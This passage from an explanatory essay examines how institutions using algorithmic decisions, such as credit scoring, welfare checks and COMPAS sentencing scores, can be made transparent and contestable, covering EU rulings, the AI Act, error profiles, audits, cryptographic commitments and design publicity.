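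| Data | The bank trained the model on 40,000 of its past loans. The inputs are income, debts and years in the current job. | See that the model has no information about her ten years with one employer |
| Error rates by group | How often the model is wrong about men, women and different age groups, and how the bank estimated this | Ask whether people like her bear more of the mistakes |
| Threshold and its reason | The threshold is 0.75, because the bank considers a bad loan three times as costly as refusing a good borrower. | See how close she was, and dispute the weighing of costs |
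| Record of the run | Income 30,000, debts 12,000, years in the job 1, score 0.71, with the date and the version of the model | Point out an entry that is wrong or misleading |
| Route of appeal | Which officer can change the decision, by when she must apply, and what evidence the officer will consider | Send proof of her ten years with the employer |

The first four items are the same for every applicant, so the bank could publish them once. The record of the run would probably help her most, because she would see the entry "1" and know what was missing.

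The bank could add a counterfactual explanation, such as how much more she would have to earn to get the loan. This helps with what computer scientists call *recourse*, changing one's circumstances to get a better decision. But as Lyons, Velloso and Miller explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), recourse in this sense assumes that the original decision was correct. Someone whose data were faulty or incomplete needs an appeal instead. The applicant is in this position, and she shouldn't have to earn more to make up for a badly designed form.

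Lyons and colleagues use *contestability* to mean the ability to challenge a decision, which requires a review process as well as an explanation. They analysed 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed ethical principles for AI. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals and thought it needed the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most of them were academics or companies, so we learn little about what people want when an algorithm has refused them something.

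Existing appeal processes often fail at a basic level. Lyons and colleagues cite reports that some American state governments did not tell people about a decision or how to appeal against it. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against the removal of content or something similar. Many of those 230 reported difficulties, such as getting no reply. One author proposes involving the people affected before anyone uses the system, and calls this "contestability by design". If people who had changed jobs within a firm had helped to test the bank's form, they might have noticed the problem with the "years" field.

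### Rights to an explanation in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When Article 22 allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have considerably strengthened these rights.

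The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender had refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it were not, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had produced the score. A bank therefore cannot escape Article 22 by buying its scores from another company. It is less clear how much an officer has to contribute before a lender no longer draws strongly on the score.

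In February 2025 the court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. Before this ruling, supporters of a right to explanation often relied, as de Laat did, on the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself.

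American law is more specific about credit. De Laat notes that credit bureaus must give consumers who ask a list of the key factors that lowered their score. With an entry such as "short time in current job", the loan applicant would know which field to look at, but she would still need a way to get the bank to reconsider.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask whoever used a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which an official has the final say. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August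 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, in a section on remedies, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a refused applicant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

### A system that learned nothing

Institutions can also make opaque decisions using rules that were not learned from data. South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how the government automatically checked applicants against bank accounts and official databases. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

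In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The judge found that officials had stayed within budget by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people", according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). The government appealed, and told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, Damons reports in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (2026). The court reserved its judgment.

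The rule about deposits is short and simple, so better methods for explaining networks would not have helped. Applicants needed to know which deposit had counted against them, and to have an appeal that worked. The organisations that brought the case argue that the databases were wrong 33% of the time and that officials rejected 99% of appeals, as Roberts reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These are the claimants' figures, not findings of the court. But if close to a third of the database results were wrong, a working appeal process should have reversed far more than 1% of the refusals that were appealed.

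### The official who uses the score

A bank officer who uses a model's score to assess a loan application needs to know what the score means, what it is for and when it is likely to be wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) recommends disclosing a model's intended uses and known weaknesses. A hiring model, for example, might come with a warning that it works less well for people with unusual careers. If the bank's software warned that its model undervalues people who have recently changed posts within a firm, the officer would know to ask the applicant about recent job changes.

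The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high COMPAS risk scores, which the judge mentioned when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the formula was secret and he could not check its accuracy.

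The court ruled against him. It noted that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings to judges that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody had validated them for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

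A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so she cannot sensibly correct for the error. She might ignore the score or use it as before. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin judges, wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that state how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well it works for particular groups. The 2026 amendments postponed this duty, so suppliers of credit-scoring systems have until December 2027 to comply.

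### Four objections to disclosure

De Laat starts from the position that institutions should open everything to everyone, then considers four objections.

One objection to publishing training data is privacy. A bank's training data, for example, include the incomes and debts of real people, and once the records are public, anyone could use them for other purposes. De Laat concludes that only oversight bodies should see whole datasets, though people should be able to inspect their own entries. This seems right, but the bank could still publish where its records came from and how many borrowers of each age they include.

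Another worry is that people will *game the system* by making themselves look more deserving than they are. De Laat mentions tax evaders who find out which donations attract attention and stop making them. He contrasts this with hotel rankings. If guests rate cleanliness, a hotel that wants a better ranking has to clean its rooms, so publishing the criteria does only good. A loan model, however, relies on indicators of repayment, which people may be able to change without becoming better borrowers.

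Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The model's proxies are loose enough to leave room for it.
2. The disclosure is about something people can change.
3. Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves the score without making the person more deserving or correcting a mistake about them.

The loan applicant could reach the score threshold by paying off 2,600 of her debts, and this would not be gaming because it would also make her a safer borrower. Moving the debt into her brother's name for a month would be gaming. The bank could withhold a detail that invites such tricks and still publish its target, its error rates and where its data came from, because no applicant can manipulate those.

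The third objection is that companies would lose their trade secrets. De Laat is sympathetic to open development but doubts that most companies will accept it, so he proposes that they disclose their models only to oversight bodies bound to secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg think secrecy is justified only where developers need it to recover what they spent on an innovation. A government that builds its own model, or pays a company to design one, has already covered the cost.

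They also point out that ordinary trade secrets tend not to last, because competitors can buy a product and take it apart. Nobody can do this with a bank's model, since its outputs are scattered among thousands of applicants. The bank may also have collected its data as a by-product of lending. Secrecy could then protect the model from competitors for a very long time in return for a fairly small investment.

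In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that national law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This is close to de Laat's compromise, but the company no longer decides by itself whether its secret outweighs someone's right to an explanation.

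The last objection is that nobody would understand a disclosed model. De Laat concludes from this that developers should prefer models people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the developer chose to use an opaque model, and can still disclose a lot that people would understand. The table for the loan applicant supports them, because she could use every item in it without understanding the model's parameters.

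De Laat also worries about stigma. If the public learns that a model treats a nationality as a sign of risk, people may become more suspicious of everyone with that nationality. He would therefore restrict such information to oversight bodies. But this would prevent people of that nationality from objecting.

### Error patterns as a reason to look further

Cofone and Strandburg treat secrecy as a *principal-agent problem*. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, but has interests of its own and can hide how well it does the job. Here the agent is an institution that makes important decisions about people, and the principal is the public. An institution that has been careless or biased is unlikely to admit that it wants secrecy for that reason. It will instead say that disclosure would let people game the algorithm or would expose trade secrets, so we shouldn't accept such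 claims without checking them.

One proposal is for institutions to routinely publish how their decisions are distributed across groups, along with an *error profile*, which shows how often the model makes each kind of mistake about each group. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. A model that is wrong about 10% of people might be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up about 22% of the population. Competitors could not use the error profile to copy the model, and applicants could not use it to game the model.

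What happens next depends on the pattern:

- If the model makes few mistakes of either kind about any group, the public has little reason to demand more in order to hold the institution accountable.
- If it makes many mistakes of both kinds, the institution should usually disclose the details, because there is little of value to protect.
- If one kind of mistake is much more common than the other, the institution has to justify the imbalance.
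- If the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, the law should presume that something is wrong until the institution shows otherwise, and require further disclosure in stages if it cannot.

Suppose a bank approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 900 of those 6,000 fail to repay. To estimate how many good borrowers it turns away, it also lends to 200 people chosen at random from the 4,000 it would normally refuse, and 130 of them repay. This suggests that about 2,600 of the 4,000 would have repaid, so the bank normally turns away almost three good borrowers for every bad loan it makes. The bank might reply that a bad loan costs three times as much as a wrongful refusal. A regulator could ask to see the calculation and whether it includes the cost to the refused applicant. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the regulator could demand the training data and eventually the model.

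This is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but it would have missed the mistake in the American hospital model, which used cost as a stand-in for need. An error profile based on cost would have looked fine. The distribution of decisions would not have raised suspicion either, since Black patients made up about 12% of patients in the study but 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward for extra help.

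Cofone and Strandburg say that institutions should ideally measure errors against the right decision, not just the recorded target. But they accept approximations based on training or test data, which would have contained the same mistake. So their claim that a model is probably unbiased if it has the same error profile for two groups is too strong. It would be safer to require institutions to publish the target along with the error rates at the first stage.

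The proposal could also flag too many models. Unequal base rates alone can produce unequal error rates, as they did with COMPAS, so most models would be flagged and the outcome would depend mainly on how well regulators judged the justifications. Cofone and Strandburg reduce the harm from false positives by treating a disparity as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of discrimination.

Missing outcomes are a harder problem, because a bank that never lends to people below its threshold doesn't know how many of them would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg answer that an institution that cannot produce an error profile has failed a minimum standard, and that a legal duty would force it to collect the information. The bank could collect it with its 200 experimental loans. But if only 20 of those loans went to people with foreign names, the estimated repayment rate for that group would have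 a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The institution would also calculate its own profile, although the argument starts from the view that we shouldn't simply trust the institution. New York's hiring audits showed how much such figures can depend on missing data and on whose records the employer includes. Someone outside the institution therefore has to be able to check the figures.

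### Auditors and courts

Auditors and courts can examine material that an institution has good reason to keep from the public. Cofone and Strandburg suggest independent auditors, expert government agencies, and courts that use *protective orders*, which let the other side's lawyers and experts see a secret but forbid them to pass it on. A judge can also examine the material in private. Loomis's lawyers could have tested the COMPAS formula under such an order without the developer's competitors seeing it.

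But an intermediary can have interests of its own. An auditor who wants a bank to hire her again may be reluctant to criticise it, and a government agency may be a poor judge of the government's own models. Cofone and Strandburg admit there is no perfect solution. They suggest paying attention to who funds auditors, and perhaps giving representatives of affected groups a legal duty of loyalty to those groups.

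American federal courts may get a rule for machine-generated evidence. In August 2025 the judiciary published a draft, Rule 707, for comment until February 2026. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the same tests as for expert testimony. These include whether the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. It still needs further approval and could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence bind only federal courts and mostly do not apply to sentencing.

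### Proving which model made the decision

An auditor also has to know that she is examining the model the bank used. Suppose the bank retrained its model a month after refusing the loan applicant. If the auditor ran the new version on the same application, she might get a score of 0.77 and conclude that the refusal was a clerical error.

The simplest remedy is a log that records the inputs, output, date, threshold and model version for every decision. If the model uses random numbers, the log should also include the starting value used to generate them. An auditor can then repeat the run and compare the results. With large networks, the results can differ slightly because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so a repeat run can't replace the logged output. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record logs automatically, and users of those systems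 will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

A dishonest bank could change its log or show the auditor a different model. To prevent this, banks can be required to publish a *commitment* to each version of the model before using it. The bank puts the file containing the parameters through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even one parameter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. When the auditor later receives the model, she computes the string herself and checks that it matches the published one.

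The bank should add a long random number to the file first. Otherwise someone could guess a small model by trial and error. If each of the four parameters had 200 plausible values, a computer could try all 1.6 billion combinations within minutes.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the bank could go further and prove to the applicant that the committed model gave her 0.71 without showing her the model. In a common type of proof, software rewrites the calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications. It then encodes them so that every step is correct only if two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so if $N$ is the number of points to choose from, a check at one random point misses a false step with a probability of at most

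$$\frac{d}{N}$$

For a calculation with a million steps, $d$ is about $10^6$, so if $N$ is $10^{38}$, a false proof has at most about one chance in $10^{32}$ of passing. The software also mixes in random numbers to hide the parameters from whoever checks the proof. Kroll and colleagues recommended combining commitments with such proofs in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

Producing a proof takes little computation for a model with four parameters but a lot for a large one. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, while the run itself takes about a second. At that rate, a bank with 500,000 applications a year would need about 14 machines working constantly. It could avoid most of this computation by producing proofs only for appeals and a random sample of other decisions.

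These methods can establish that the bank applied the same model to everyone, but not that the model is accurate or that its inputs make sense. The loan applicant could receive a flawless proof that the model gives 0.71 to someone with "1" in the "years" field. An auditor would still have to study the model itself, perhaps in a secure room at the bank, to find out whether that field makes the score inaccurate.

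### Design publicity

Citizens who have never applied for a loan may still want to know whether banks should judge people this way. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm as we would explain a chair, by what its makers wanted it to do. A chair has a broad base because they wanted it to be stable. The institution should publish three things about its algorithm:

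- *Value transparency* is about the goal and why it is worth pursuing. The bank might say that it wants to lend to as many people as it can without losing money.
- *Translation transparency* is about how the developers turned that goal into something measurable, such as repayment within 30 days and a threshold of 0.75.
- *Performance transparency* is about how well the algorithm achieves the goal, and which tests and data support this.

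Loi and colleagues think explanations of single decisions cannot do this. If the bank tells the applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, it takes for granted that income is a fair basis for the decision. She also cannot tell from her own case whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another. Such an explanation can even mislead. It might show that the decision would have been different if the applicant had been of another race, which looks like discrimination, but the developers may have included race to make error rates more equal between groups.

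Design publicity would probably have exposed the fault in the hospital model that the error profile would have missed. Anyone who read that the goal was to find patients who needed extra help, and that the developers had used future cost to measure need, could have asked whether equally sick people cost the same. Design publicity might also have helped in South Africa. Loi and colleagues say the goal of an algorithm's designers should match the reasons of the people who use it. The grant was supposed to support people without an income, but the High Court found that the application process served to limit the number of recipients.

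They also apply John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, that a fair procedure can make its results fair. They conclude that if an algorithm pursues a justifiable goal, achieves it to a justifiable degree and treats everyone consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. This is plausible for mistakes that nobody could reasonably have avoided. For example, some people with a score of 0.71 will repay, and the bank cannot know which. The argument is much less convincing once the loan applicant has shown that the form misrepresents her employment, because the bank could correct that mistake. A justifiable procedure would therefore presumably have to include an appeal.

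Publishing a goal does not give anyone the power to change it. A bank could openly say it cares only about profit and prove that its model is profitable. Loi and colleagues want people to debate such choices and institutions to revise them, but this depends on regulators, journalists and customers who can put pressure on the bank.

### Outside evaluators at frontier developers

A bank that rents a language model usually doesn't know how the developer trained it, so the bank can't publish that information. It has to rely on what the developer discloses and on whoever has checked the developer's claims. Until recently, the companies that build the most capable models mostly decided what outsiders could examine.

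In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed independent evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

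Embedded evaluators could see what customers cannot, such as unreleased models and embarrassing test results. But they would depend on the company for access and perhaps for their pay, which is the problem Cofone and Strandburg describe with intermediaries. A company could also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when its evaluators became inconvenient. Both risks would be smaller if a law guaranteed the evaluators' access and let them publish their findings without the company's permission.

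These proposals are mainly about the dangers of very capable systems, such as their use in cyberattacks. An evaluator could approve a model as safe in this sense without checking how it scores letters from loan applicants, so the bank would still have to test that itself.
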